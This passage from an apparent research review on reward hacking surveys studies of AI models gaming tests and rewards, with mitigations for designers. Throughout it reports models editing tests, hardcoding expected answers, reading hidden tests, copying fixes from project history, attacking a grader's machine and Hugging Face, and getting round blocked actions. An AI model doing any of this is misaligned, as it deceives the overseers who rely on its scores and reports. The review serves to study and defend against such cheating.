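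How often the search succeeded depended heavily on the model. Claude Sonnet 4 found a passing fix that behaved differently from the correct one for 22.4% of the tasks, while the stronger Claude Sonnet 5.5 averaged 57.8% over three runs. Some of these differences may be harmless, since Sonnet 5.5's fix behaved differently on a case mentioned in the task description in only 21.8% of tasks. Still, if a designer's reviewer finds no exploits, a better reviewer might find some.

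In *SpecGuard*, Biyani and Dvijotham (2026) measured how often automated checks miss a known fault. They altered the tests for programming tasks to contradict the written instructions. A language-model judge using a majority vote of five opinions missed the contradiction in 39.8% of altered tasks and raised a false alarm on 2.3% of unaltered ones. Their own system translates the instructions and the tests separately into a formal language and checks whether they conflict. It wrongly cleared only 8.1% of altered tasks and raised a false alarm on 6.0% of unaltered ones. But it gave no verdict on 34.9% of altered tasks, so it caught about 57% of the contradictions, slightly fewer than the judge's 60%.

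No comparable hit rates or false-alarm rates seem to be available for language models that review robotics or game rewards. Designers can still use the models' suggestions if they test them. They can ask for each exploit as a script, run it, and compare its return with that of a competent attempt, so a false alarm wastes little time. If a behaviour is too hard to script, they can train an agent to perform it using a separate reward, then score the result under the original reward.

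### Repairs

Blocking one exploit can lead the agent to another. Lyu and colleagues repeated four of their runs with a rule that rejected one kind of empty answer, and in all four the model learned to exploit the judge with a different kind.

Adding several penalties at once makes it hard to tell which of them works. *HERALD* warns that terms can offset each other, for example when using fewer tools raises an agent's reward enough to make up for a penalty for cheating. The designer should therefore add one penalty at a time and repeat the paired tests after each change.

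Even so, Wang and colleagues used repeated attack and repair to reduce the share of exploitable tasks on four benchmarks from nearly 100% to under 10%. Two of the four had no exploitable tasks left after at most three rounds. A stronger attacker might have found more exploits.

A repair can also stop the intended behaviour from earning reward. Rajan used a language model to write extra tests to block the exploits it had found, and 61.9% of the new tests rejected the correct solution. A language-model judge marked seven exploitable tasks as repaired, but running the tests confirmed only one of the repairs. After every repair, a designer should check that a competent attempt still scores well.

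It is hard to confirm that an exploit is gone. Fuchs and colleagues warn that a second search may miss it by chance, since searches with different seeds found partly different strategies. Rerunning the old agent isn't a reliable test either, because a small change in the goalie can make the agent fail without removing the weakness. Playtesters therefore have to imitate the old strategy themselves.

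The check is easier when the designer changes only the reward, because the recorded episodes could still happen in the environment. The designer can save the episodes from every exploit and rescore them after each repair, as long as the recordings include everything the new reward measures. Even if the old exploits now score badly, the designer has to train new agents to find out what scores well.

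## Pass-or-fail tests as rewards for language models

The language models that review rewards for exploits have often learned to code from a simple reward: 1 if the tests pass and 0 if they don't. A program called a verifier runs the tests and returns this number. In mathematics, the verifier usually compares the model's final answer with a stored one.

SWE-bench is a widely used set of programming tasks, each based on a fault that people fixed in one of 12 open-source Python projects. As OpenAI describes it, the model gets a description of the fault and the code from before the fix. The verifier applies the model's changes and runs two groups of tests. The first group fails on the old code and should pass once the fault is gone. The second should pass both before and after the fix, to catch changes that break something else. The model succeeds only if every test passes.

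In training, a model makes several attempts at each task, and one common method compares each attempt's reward with the group's average. If a pass earns 1 and a fail earns 0, and seven of eight attempts are honest and fail while one passes by cheating, the average is 0.125. The cheating attempt is 0.875 above the average and each honest one is 0.125 below it, so training makes cheating more likely. If all eight attempts pass, one of them by cheating, every reward equals the average and training doesn't discourage the cheating.

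Whether the tests pass depends on the tests themselves, but also on which files the model can read or change, how long its program may run, whether it can reach the internet, and how the verifier collects the results. The one-line reward includes none of these details, just as the boat's reward didn't include the fact that targets return.

### Exploiting a test's content or its machinery

Some exploits work because the tests check only some of the possible inputs. Suppose a model has to write a function that sorts lists, and the tests try three lists. A program that stores the three expected results passes without sorting anything. Adding tests helps, but a program wrong on 1% of inputs still passes 100 randomly chosen tests 37% of the time.

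Other exploits involve the system that runs the tests. The model might change the test file, or find a copy of the answers left in a folder it can read. A designer can't learn from the three lists that the test file is writable.

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) sorts exploits into six classes. Thaman doesn't divide them into content and machinery, so the second column is a judgement made for this report, and some exploits involve both.

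| Class of exploit | Mainly exploits | What a designer would have to check |
|---|---|---|
| Tailoring the work to known test cases | Content | Whether the tests cover cases the model can't guess |
| Satisfying a shallow check of the output | Content | Whether empty or invented output would pass |
| Skipping required steps and inventing their results | Content | Whether the verifier recalculates earlier results |
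| Finding answers in nearby files | Machinery | Everything the model can read |
| Changing the tests, scoring code or settings | Machinery | Everything the model can change |
| Crashing or stalling the verifier | Machinery | What score a run gets when the verifier fails |

### What the model can see and change

The measurements below come from evaluations in which the models received no reward for their scores, so they measure habits the models brought from training. Each study counts cheating in its own way. In *EvalSafetyGap*, a survey of AI evaluation and safety, Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) avoid comparing numbers from studies whose protocols measure different things, and they warn against treating published cases of cheating as estimates of how common it is.

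METR, an organisation that evaluates advanced AI models, tested an early version of OpenAI's o3 on two of its own sets of tasks (*Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking*, 2025). The model cheated in 0.7% of runs on HCAST, a collection of mostly software tasks, and more than 43 times as often on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, which works out at 30% of runs or more. On one RE-Bench task, it eventually cheated in every run.

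METR suggests that o3 cheated more on RE-Bench because it could see the entire scoring function there. In one case, asked to write a fast program, the model wrote one that interfered with the timing and returned the answer the scoring system had already calculated. But the RE-Bench tasks may also have been harder, and METR ran them with different software around the model, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of visible scoring code.

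In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) varied models' access to the tests. They altered the tests for existing coding tasks to contradict the written descriptions and told models to follow the descriptions, so any pass meant that the model had cheated. When they hid the tests, cheating fell almost to zero, but models also did worse on the original tasks. Letting models read the tests but not change them restored most of the lost performance. It also stopped models from passing by editing the tests, but not from writing code that recognised particular test cases.

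Thaman tested a broader set of precautions on 13 models. In the ordinary set-up, the models could read scoring scripts and other revealing files. The hardened set-up restricted file access, protected the files that affect scoring, checked outputs more strictly and verified each step. The share of runs with an exploit fell from 6.5% to 0.8%, while the success rate hardly changed, from 83.2% to 82.8%.

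Thaman defends the ordinary set-up as typical, and gives SWE-bench as an example of a benchmark whose test files an agent can read. OpenAI says that models taking SWE-bench can't see the tests. Both could be right about different installations, but someone who knew only that the reward was "1 if the tests pass" couldn't tell whether a model could read the tests.

Hidden tests may not stay hidden either. METR (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol used intermediate submissions to reveal information about one task's hidden tests. In another task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

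### When honest work is hard or impossible

Cheating rates in *ImpossibleBench* depended heavily on the tasks. OpenAI's GPT-5 cheated on 76% of SWE-bench tasks in which one test expected a wrong result, and on 54% of those in which tests contradicted each other, so that no ordinary program could pass them all. On LiveCodeBench, which has shorter, self-contained problems, it cheated on only 2.9% of tasks with one wrong test, though it also had fewer tools there.

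These figures don't measure how often GPT-5 cheats on ordinary work, because no honest attempt could pass the tests. The models could also submit up to ten times per task and learned after each submission which tests had failed. Allowing several submissions raised the average cheating rate on the contradictory SWE-bench tasks from 33% to 38%.

When Zhong and colleagues let models stop and flag a faulty task for a person, GPT-5's cheating rate on those tasks fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%. The option reduced cheating much less for Claude Opus 4.1. If the reward is 1 for passing and 0 for everything else, a model that correctly reports a broken test gets 0, the same as a model that writes nothing.

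All of Thaman's tasks had an honest solution, but the harder versions took more work to solve honestly. They had more data, tighter limits and extra hidden checks, but the same opportunities for exploits. All 13 models exploited the harder versions more often. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's exploit rate rose from 13.9% to 22.3%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 0% to 1.8%, though the second increase is too small to be reliable by itself. The experiment with maths judges showed the same pattern.

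### Instructions and training

Vague instructions do not fully explain why language models cheat. According to METR, the boat in CoastRunners had no general knowledge of what its designers wanted, but a modern language model can often describe what its designers want. METR asked o3 ten times whether one of its cheating plans followed the user's intention, and it answered no every time.

Telling o3 not to cheat had little effect in METR's test. On one task, its first response contained a plan to cheat in 16 of 20 runs (80%) with the original prompt. The rate was also 80% when the prompt asked o3 not to cheat, 70% when it asked o3 not to "reward hack", and 95% when it asked for methods the designer probably intended (reproduced in Rogero, 2026, *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*). With 20 runs per prompt, those differences could easily be chance.

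Zhong and colleagues got a very different result on their contradictory LiveCodeBench tasks. A more detailed prompt, with an instruction to stop and explain if a test conflicted with the description, reduced GPT-5's cheating from 92% to 1%. The models and tasks were different from METR's, so the two results don't contradict each other, but a designer can't assume a prompt that works on one task will work on another.

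How a model is trained seems to matter too. Thaman compared two DeepSeek models with the same architecture and initial training on text. DeepSeek-V3 then learned mainly from examples of good responses, while DeepSeek-R1-Zero learned by reinforcement learning. V3 exploited the tests in 0.6% of runs (95% interval 0.1% to 2.6%) and R1-Zero in 13.9% (10.0% to 18.5%).

This comparison covers only one pair of models, and it is observational because all of their later training differed, not just the use of reinforcement learning. The sample sizes Thaman describes come to about 275 scored runs per model, so V3's rate represents one or two exploits and R1-Zero's about 38. Some of Thaman's rates for single task families are as low as 0.4%, which doesn't seem possible with fewer than 100 runs in each. Those breakdowns need explaining, but the overall gap is too large to be a rounding error.

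### Deciding what counts as cheating

Estimates of a model's ability can depend heavily on how researchers treat cheating. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long skilled people take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. In June 2026, METR calculated three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol from the same runs.

| How METR scored the cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% interval |
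|---|---|---|
| As failures, its usual method | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | None given |

The last value is at least 24 times the first. Leaving out the cheating attempts also removed all the data for several informative long tasks, so the middle interval extends to more than five years of full-time work. METR doesn't consider any of the three a robust measurement. It also says GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model it had evaluated with the same basic software.

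METR's counts include only the cheating it detected. In 2025, METR looked for cheating on RE-Bench by inspecting unusually high scores by hand. That didn't work on HCAST, where many tasks are only pass or fail, so METR had a language model flag suspicious runs for people to review. When METR tried both methods on another model's RE-Bench runs, the two methods together found five cases, only two of which were found by both. METR therefore warns that its counts may be much too low.

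Automatic judges can also disagree about whether an agent cheated. In *Incident-Arena*, Fu, Drabla and colleagues (2026) asked AI agents to repair faults in 20 working copies of business software, then had four language models check the recorded runs for cheating. On the same 2,272 runs, one judge flagged 15% as at least suspicious and another flagged 68%. The four judges placed between 0% and 3.2% of runs in the most serious category. Much of the disagreement was therefore about milder conduct, such as looking for solution files without using them.

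Fu and colleagues don't claim that any judge is more accurate than the others. Their comparison leaves out runs that any judge refused to rate, and one judge refused 696 of 3,000. If the refused runs were unusually suspicious, the true rates would be higher.

### Tests that experts had approved

Experts can read both the reward and the tests and still miss serious faults. In 2024, OpenAI had experienced software engineers review 1,699 SWE-bench tasks, three to a task. The 500 tasks they kept became SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI later audited 138 of these that o3 had failed to solve consistently in 64 runs, and at least six engineers reviewed each.

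Whale Alert's *OpenAI audit says popular SWE-bench Verified benchmark is ‘contaminated’ by broken tests* (2026), a news summary, reports that 59.4% of the audited tasks had faults. That is about 82 tasks, or at least 16% of the full 500. Tests for 35.5% of the audited tasks required details, such as specific function names, that the task description didn't mention. Tests for another 18.8% checked for features unrelated to the description.

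Both kinds of fault can make a verifier reject correct work. They are evidence that experts misjudged the tests, but they aren't exploits. The audit was also much more likely to find such faults, because it examined tasks that a strong model kept failing. To find exploits, OpenAI would have had to examine solutions that passed. The 59.4% therefore can't be the fault rate for all 500 tasks, and it is almost no evidence of how many accept wrong answers.

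OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) recommended a different benchmark, SWE-bench Pro. Less than five months later, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks were also broken. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the broken tasks were too strict, too vague or misleading.

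SWE-bench Pro's setup also had a flaw, which let some models copy fixes from the projects' recorded history. The Decoder reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, had already dropped the benchmark for this reason. Cursor, a company that makes coding software, used a language model to review 731 runs by Claude Opus 4.8 Max. Rogero reports that the reviewing model classified 63% of the successful runs as having retrieved a known fix instead of working one out.

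When Cursor removed access to the history and restricted the internet, the model's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, according to Hyrax (2026), a software company's blog. If the 63% figure is right, the model had looked up fixes for about 55% of all tasks. Since its score fell by only 14 points, it could apparently solve most of those tasks without looking up the fixes, though it may have remembered some from training.

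The original score of 87.1% should have looked suspicious anyway. If about 30% of the tasks reject correct work, a model that doesn't cheat would be unlikely to score much above 70%. The score was a weaker warning than the StarCraft returns above 20, because a model might also pass a vague task by guessing what the test requires.

Faulty tests can also encourage exploits in training. A task whose test rejects every solution that follows the description is much like one of Zhong and colleagues' impossible tasks. If only passing is rewarded, every rewarded attempt at such a task departs from the description. Neither OpenAI's audits nor *ImpossibleBench* measured the effect of training on these tasks, but the arithmetic of the eight attempts suggests that it would favour cheating.

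### Attacking a test before using it

*Incident-Arena* is a benchmark, not a training environment, but Fu and colleagues looked for flaws in its tasks before their final evaluation, much as Rajan did with programming tasks. They had several agents try to game each task and others look for unfair requirements, then fixed the problems they found.

For each task, a scripted repair also had to succeed and an agent that did nothing had to fail. These checks rule out only the simplest faults. The original SWE-bench fixes passed their own tests, so the first check wouldn't have revealed tests that reject other correct fixes. The second check catches tests that reward doing nothing, but it misses any exploit that requires the agent to act.

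The agent cannot see the final verifier's checks. They test whether the software works under continued traffic, then whether the repair survives a restart or a repeat of the fault. They also test whether the agent stayed within its permissions and left protected data intact. These checks prevent an agent from passing with a temporary fix, which might pass a simple test of whether the software is running.

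Fu and colleagues also built a version of one task in which an outside process restored the fault about once a second, so no repair could last. Agents reported success in 11 of 17 runs, and the verifier marked all 11 as failures. These were probably honest mistakes, since each agent had tested the software in the brief interval when it worked. A false report alone couldn't pass this task, but the experiment didn't test deliberate attacks on the verifier.

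In one earlier version, Claude Opus 5 did carry out such an attack by running its own code on the machine that graded its work. Fu and colleagues attribute this to a badly built task, in which they had left out the criteria for submitting an answer.

### Which exploits designers now expect

A designer in 2026 should expect a model to change tests it can write to and copy answers it can read. These forecasts are specific enough that a training run could prove them wrong, and designers can base precautions directly on them. Thaman's hardened set-up blocked most exploits without anyone predicting the exact steps a model would take. Thaman expects the benefit to shrink as models find subtler exploits, and notes that rules written for known exploits may miss new ones.

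Particular exploits are much harder to foresee. METR had tested its tasks on people and AI agents beforehand, partly to make the tasks robust to cheating, but o3 still found ways to cheat. Dharna and colleagues argue, based on the cases they collected, that large models trained on internet data still surprise their developers, and that the models' abilities can make the older failures worse.

Rogero reports that when the developers of the Qwen models blocked certain actions on GitHub, a website that stores code, agents tried to get around the block with other commands. In July 2026, OpenAI models attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and benchmarks, apparently to cheat on their assigned tests. A designer could have predicted in general terms that a model that could reach the internet might look for answers there, but to predict this attack, the designer would have had to treat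 another company's computers as part of the environment.

Designers also can't assume that more capable models will cheat more or less. Zhong and colleagues generally found more cheating among more capable models, but the newer Claude models cheated less than an older one. Rogero describes another benchmark on which more capable models cheated less overall. A designer who has measured one model's exploits therefore needs to retest the verifier before using it to train the next model.

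## What a clean test result leaves open

Suppose a designer has done the calculations on paper, solved a small model and searched the simulator without finding an exploit. The result from the small model is firm, but it covers only the facts included in the model. The search result is weaker because it shows only that certain algorithms found no exploit with a certain amount of computing, and the real training run will usually be longer and may use a larger network.

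A longer run can reach behaviour that a trial would probably miss. Suppose an exploit takes eight particular moves in a row, and an untrained agent picks each move at random from four. It will make all eight about once in 65,000 attempts, so a trial of 10,000 attempts has an 86% chance of missing the exploit. In a run of a million attempts, the agent will find it about 15 times, and training will reinforce it.

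More training and a larger network don't change the optimum, which depends only on the reward and the environment. They help the agent get closer to it, so the best policy the agent can find may change completely. Better sensors and finer control can also change the optimum itself, because they make new policies possible.

### Nine flawed rewards and stronger agents

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, tested what happens as agents get stronger. They used the Atari game Riverraid and simulations of road traffic, a city's response to COVID-19, and blood glucose control in diabetes. For each of nine proxy rewards, they trained networks of different sizes and measured how each scored on a separate true reward. The largest networks were 100 to 10,000 times the size of the smallest. In some environments they also varied the length of training, the precision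 of the agent's actions or the quality of its observations.

| Environment | Flaw in the proxy | True reward fell | Sudden shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalises acceleration too little | No | No |
| Traffic | Penalises lane changes too little | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Uses average speed instead of commuting time | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Measures speed only near a merge | Yes | Yes |
| COVID-19 | Penalises harm to health too little | No | No |
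| COVID-19 | Ignores political cost | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid | Gives smooth movement too little weight | No | No |
| Riverraid | Adds a penalty for shooting | No | No |
| Glucose | Uses health risk instead of cost | Yes | No |

The true reward fell in five of the nine cases, and in four of these the agent's behaviour changed abruptly at a certain network size. In one traffic simulation, the agent controlled cars joining a highway and earned reward for the average speed of all cars. Small networks learned to merge, which slowed the other traffic slightly, while larger networks stopped their cars on the ramp.

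Stopping can earn more reward than merging because it can keep the average speed higher. Suppose one car is waiting to join twenty others travelling at 30 metres per second, and merging would leave all twenty-one travelling at 28. The average speed is 28 if the car merges and about 28.6 if it stays parked, since (20 × 30 + 0)/21 ≈ 28.6. Anyone could calculate this before training, but a designer who tested only small networks would have seen the cars merge and had no obvious reason to check.

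The five failures aren't equally convincing. In the glucose case, larger networks reduced the patient's risk of dangerously low blood sugar but used more insulin. Pan and colleagues count this as a failure because they take the true reward to be the expected cost to a patient with little money, but many patients would call it better treatment. Pan and colleagues deliberately built flaws into the rewards, so five in nine isn't an estimate of how often designers' own rewards fail.

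Pan and colleagues' results also suggest that a designer can't test one kind of strength, such as network size, and assume the result holds for another, such as training time. In Riverraid, larger networks did no harm under the proxy that gave smooth movement too little weight. But when they trained an agent for longer on what appears to be the same proxy, its true reward rose and then fell. Under a different Riverraid reward, for surviving without shooting, some agents found a bug that held the plane still at the start of the level while the game ran on.

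### Larger language models

Pan and colleagues expected reward hacking to become more pronounced as AI systems grew. Some work on language models supports this. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) found a threshold in one coding environment, where only larger models hacked substantially. The rate was 48% for a 7-billion-parameter model and 65% for a 14-billion-parameter model. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) reports that confirmed cheating generally increased with successive model releases before GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, though not at every step. It treats this as a description of the results, not a property of the models, because the rates also depend on which exploits each task makes available.

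Other studies found the opposite or no effect. *SpecBench* (2026) compares coding agents' scores on tests they can see with their scores on hidden ones. The gap was smaller for stronger models, but even the strongest had one. In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), larger models also hacked less, but a 32-billion-parameter model with an improved reward and clean data still had a hacking rate of 11.9%. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained models of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters with a weak verifier, and all three exploited it at similar rates.

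These results can all be right, because a larger language model may be better both at finding exploits and at doing the task honestly, which leaves it less to gain from cheating. Its developers may also have trained it not to cheat. In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, models trained to follow instructions were better at finding ways to exploit an evaluator, while safety training could partly suppress the cheating. A model that passes a test may still be able to cheat.

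In *EvilGenie* (2025), as in *ImpossibleBench*, how often agents gamed the tests depended heavily on the tasks. Three coding agents wrote the expected test answers into their programs on at most 2.1% of 145 clear problems. On nine problems whose tests rejected some reasonable solutions, they did so 22% to 44% of the time. Nine problems are too few to estimate the rate precisely, but the difference is large.

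### Why the true reward can fall

Goodhart's law, from economics, is that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024) looked for cases where the true reward rises and then falls as an algorithm optimises a proxy harder. They used environments small enough for value iteration, such as grids, trees and random networks of up to 512 situations, and collected 30,400 data points. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of experiments.

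This percentage counts even tiny falls. Karwowski and colleagues also generated the true rewards at random and made each proxy by blending a true reward with another random reward. People don't write rewards this way, so we can't infer much from the percentage about how often a designer's reward will fail.

Their geometric explanation is more widely useful. Each policy is a point whose coordinates are its visit counts, and the possible points form a solid with flat faces. A reward function is a direction in this space. When an algorithm optimises the proxy, the point moves in the proxy's direction. If the true reward's direction is less than 90 degrees away, the true reward rises too. But the point eventually reaches a face, where the environment allows no further movement in that direction, and it has to slide along the face. The proxy keeps rising, but the true reward may fall.

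This suggests a rule for stopping early. The designer chooses an angle θ as an upper limit on how far the true reward's direction might be from the proxy's, and training stops when

(gain in proxy return) / (distance moved) < sin θ × (length of the proxy)

Distance here means the change in visit counts, and the proxy's length is measured after removing any part that can't affect the ranking of policies.

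Suppose θ is 30 degrees and the proxy has length 1, so the threshold is 0.5. At first the point moves in the proxy's direction and gains 1 per unit of distance. A face then turns it 50 degrees from that direction, and the gain drops to cos 50° ≈ 0.64, so training continues. At the next face, the path would be 70 degrees from the proxy's direction and the gain only 0.34, so training stops.

Suppose the true reward lies 30 degrees from the proxy. If it is on the side away from the path, it is 100 degrees from the path, and further training would reduce it by about 0.17 per unit. If it is on the same side as the path, further training would raise it by about 0.77 per unit. The rule avoids the possible loss but also gives up the possible gain.

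With a correct θ, the rule prevented every fall in the experiments but reduced the average reward by 10% to 44%, depending on the environment. If θ is too small, the outcome can be as bad as with no rule. Someone who has unknowingly left safety out of a reward has no good way to choose θ unless experts can judge the true value of enough behaviour to estimate it. Estimating visit counts in large environments also takes a lot of resources.

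A designer can instead watch for signs of trouble during training. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* tested one such signal on medical tasks, using the consensus score of a panel of reference judges as the standard. Stopping where the signal peaked gave a consensus score at most 0.13% below that of the best stopping point. Following the weak verifier's score to the end of training gave one 0.45% to 1.81% below. These losses are small, and the signal has no guarantee like the one from θ.

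### Treating the written reward as evidence

A robot can also allow for mistakes in its reward. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, introduced the inference that Ratner and colleagues and He and Dragan later used to help people design rewards. For the environment the designer has in mind, it assumes that

P(written reward | true reward) ∝ exp(β × true return in that environment)

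The true return is the return, under the true reward, of the behaviour that the written reward produces. A higher β represents a more reliable designer. Bayes' rule then gives a probability for each possible true reward.

In their main example, a designer plans for a robot that will cross grass and dirt, but the robot later encounters lava. The written reward has no penalty for lava. The original environment contained no lava, so a lava penalty would not have changed the robot's behaviour there, and the missing penalty is no evidence that lava is safe.

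Suppose the weight on a patch of lava is equally likely to be −10, 0 or 10, and crossing it saves four steps worth 1 point each. The average weight is 0, so a robot that maximises its average score will cross. A robot that plans for the worst weight will go around, because crossing would score −10 + 4 = −6, compared with 0 for going around.

In simulations, this kind of cautious planning reliably kept the robot off the lava when the robot had a separate indicator for each type of terrain. It also helped when the robot saw only raw measurements. It worked less well when a program first classified every patch as grass, dirt or target, because the program could classify lava as a target.

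Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that the same caution would make the robot avoid a pot of gold if it had never seen one. They suggest that the robot could ask the designer instead. Their method also requires solving many planning problems, and it assumes that designers' errors are random. But the experts Booth and colleagues observed made a systematic error, judging rewards one step at a time.

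Exploits in the original environment are a more serious problem. If the designer had the CoastRunners course in mind and used its score as the reward, the method would treat circling in the lagoon as evidence of what the designer wanted. The method protects against rewards that fail in new situations, but it assumes that the reward works roughly as intended in the situations the designer considered.

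### Staying close to a trusted policy

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines reward hacking relative to a base policy that already behaves acceptably. A proxy is reasonable if it correlates with the true reward in the situations this policy visits. Reward hacking occurs if optimising the proxy leaves the true reward lower than it was under the base policy. This definition is less strict than the one in the hackability theorems, because the two rewards may disagree completely about situations the base policy rarely or never visits.

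Those are also the situations where the correlation says least, so the method subtracts a penalty for visiting them:

proxy return − λ × D(new visits, base visits)

Here λ sets the strength of the penalty and D measures the difference between the two policies' visits. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that, with a suitable penalty, this quantity gives a lower bound on the improvement in true reward. A weaker correlation requires a stronger penalty.

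They recommend basing D on the chi-squared divergence, which adds up (new share − base share)² / base share over all situations and actions. Suppose a boat's base policy spends 1% of its time in the lagoon. The divergence is about 0.01 for a policy that spends 2% of its time there and about 24 for one that spends 50%. Developers of language models usually penalise differences in actions instead. A boat can make one unusual turn and then spend the rest of the race in the lagoon, so its actions may differ little from the base policy's even though the situations it visits differ greatly.

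Laidlaw and colleagues tested the method in the traffic, COVID-19 and glucose simulations, and on a language model trained with human feedback. Penalising differences in state visits produced higher true rewards than penalising differences in actions. Pan and colleagues had found that hacking occurred even where the proxy and the true reward correlated strongly, so the penalty is still needed when the correlation is good.

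But the penalty applies to improvements as well as exploits. Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, examined this in four gridworlds. In each, they compared a safe starting policy, a policy that exploited the reward and a policy trained on the true reward, then checked whether the last would score highest under any λ. In one environment it never did. In the others, the share of runs with a suitable λ ranged from 0% to 100%, depending on the environment, the measure of distance and how they built the policies. Opryshko and colleagues were promoting a rival method, and small gridworlds may not be typical, but the conflict arises whenever the best policy is far from the trusted one.

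A trusted policy could also help detect bad ones. Pan and colleagues built several detectors that compare a new policy's actions with a trusted policy's. Each detector had at least one task on which it gave a bad policy a higher alarm score than a good one less than 60% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

### Rewarding steps an overseer approves

In some exploits, an early action earns nothing by itself but makes a later reward possible. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) removes the incentive to set these up by training the agent to maximise only the reward for its current action, as if the discount factor were 0. An overseer adds approval for actions that seem likely to be useful later, but must judge each action without seeing its actual consequences.

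Farquhar and colleagues tried this on a language model that first wrote tests for a programming task and then wrote code to pass them. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write tests that were correct but all had the same expected answer, so a trivial program could pass them. It earned high rewards but did badly on separate, better tests, where a model trained with MONA did much better despite earning less measured reward. MONA also prevented exploits that ordinary training produced in a loan application task and in a gridworld where the agent could block a camera.

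MONA doesn't prevent exploits that earn their reward in a single step. In the earlier two-state example, a short-sighted agent will circle forever unless going towards the finish gets over 1 point more approval than circling. The overseer has to recognise useful steps and give them enough approval, but doesn't have to foresee the exploits an agent might set up.

MONA's main drawback is that the agent gives up good strategies that people can't foresee. AlphaGo's move 37 looked like a blunder to top players, so overseers would probably have given it little approval. Farquhar and colleagues developed MONA for future systems with strongly superhuman abilities. They don't recommend it for today's systems because they think the risks from unfamiliar strategies are still limited. Designers also can't recover the lost strategies by basing approval on results, because in the researchers' experiments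 this could bring back multi-step exploits.

### Screening each training update

Opryshko and colleagues let an agent plan ahead, but they control which experiences it learns from. When a reward differs noticeably from what the agent expects, their program trains two temporary copies of the agent, one with the new experience and one without. It then uses what the agent has already learned about rewards to estimate each copy's return. If the copy trained with the new experience gets the lower estimate, the program discards the experience.

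In one gridworld, an agent was meant to move a box upwards, but a cell at the bottom gave it 5 points each time it stepped there. Repeatedly collecting those points moved the box down. An agent that had already learned the value of moving the box up rated this plan low, so the method rejected the experiences that led to it. Across four gridworlds and three simulated robots, the method prevented exploits and did about as well as training on the true reward. For the robots, training took 1.8 to 4.2 times as long.

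The method also guarantees that, if its estimates are always within ε of the true return, it rejects any experience that would lower the true return by more than 2ε. With estimates accurate to within 5 points, a single accepted experience can lower the true return by at most 10 points compared with leaving it out. The guarantee doesn't limit the total loss from many accepted experiences, and nothing ensures that ε is small.

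The agent must also begin with experience that contains no exploits. Random movement was enough for the simulated robots. For the gridworlds, Opryshko and colleagues collected this experience in versions with the exploit removed, which a designer could do only after identifying the exploit. They say the method wouldn't prevent the circling in CoastRunners if the agent had already learned to value the points. In the tomato-watering gridworld, the method worked only when the program that tested the two copies had access to the plants' true state.

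### When to call the work done

None of these methods removes the need for testing, so the designer needs a rule for when to stop testing. The criteria below are a practical suggestion, not an established standard. The last column lists findings that should trigger a new review.

| Criterion | What the designer records | What triggers a new review |
|---|---|---|
| Written prediction | The expected behaviour and range of scores, before any training | A score outside the range, or unexpected behaviour within it |
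| Independent task measure | A measure kept out of training and repairs | It falls or stops rising while the reward keeps rising |
| Strongest optimiser tried | The algorithms, network sizes, run lengths and number of seeds | The real run goes beyond any of them |
| Conditions covered | The environments, tasks, starting models, time limits, discount factors and access | A change to any of them |

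A clean result should be reported with an upper limit on how often runs would find an exploit. If 20 independent runs find none, up to 14% of such runs could still find one, at 95% confidence. With 100 clean runs, the limit is 3%. These limits apply only to runs like those in the test, so at least some runs should use the real algorithm and the largest network the designer can train. Comparing several network sizes also helps, but given the sudden shifts that Pan and colleagues found, a steady trend doesn't show that the next size is safe.

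A list of the conditions behind a clean result can easily omit some that matter. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), some language models learned to cheat under direct reinforcement learning while others didn't, so a clean result with one starting model may not hold for another. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), agents that could remember earlier games tended to keep cheating once they had started, which a test of separate games would miss. The order of the tasks can also matter. Deng and colleagues used their simulator to find orderings of the same tasks that allowed 96.6% more training before cheating took over.

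A new review can sometimes reuse earlier work. If only the network has grown, the calculations on paper and the small model still apply, and the designer can repeat just the search. If the game changes so that targets return after a boat hits them, all three are out of date.
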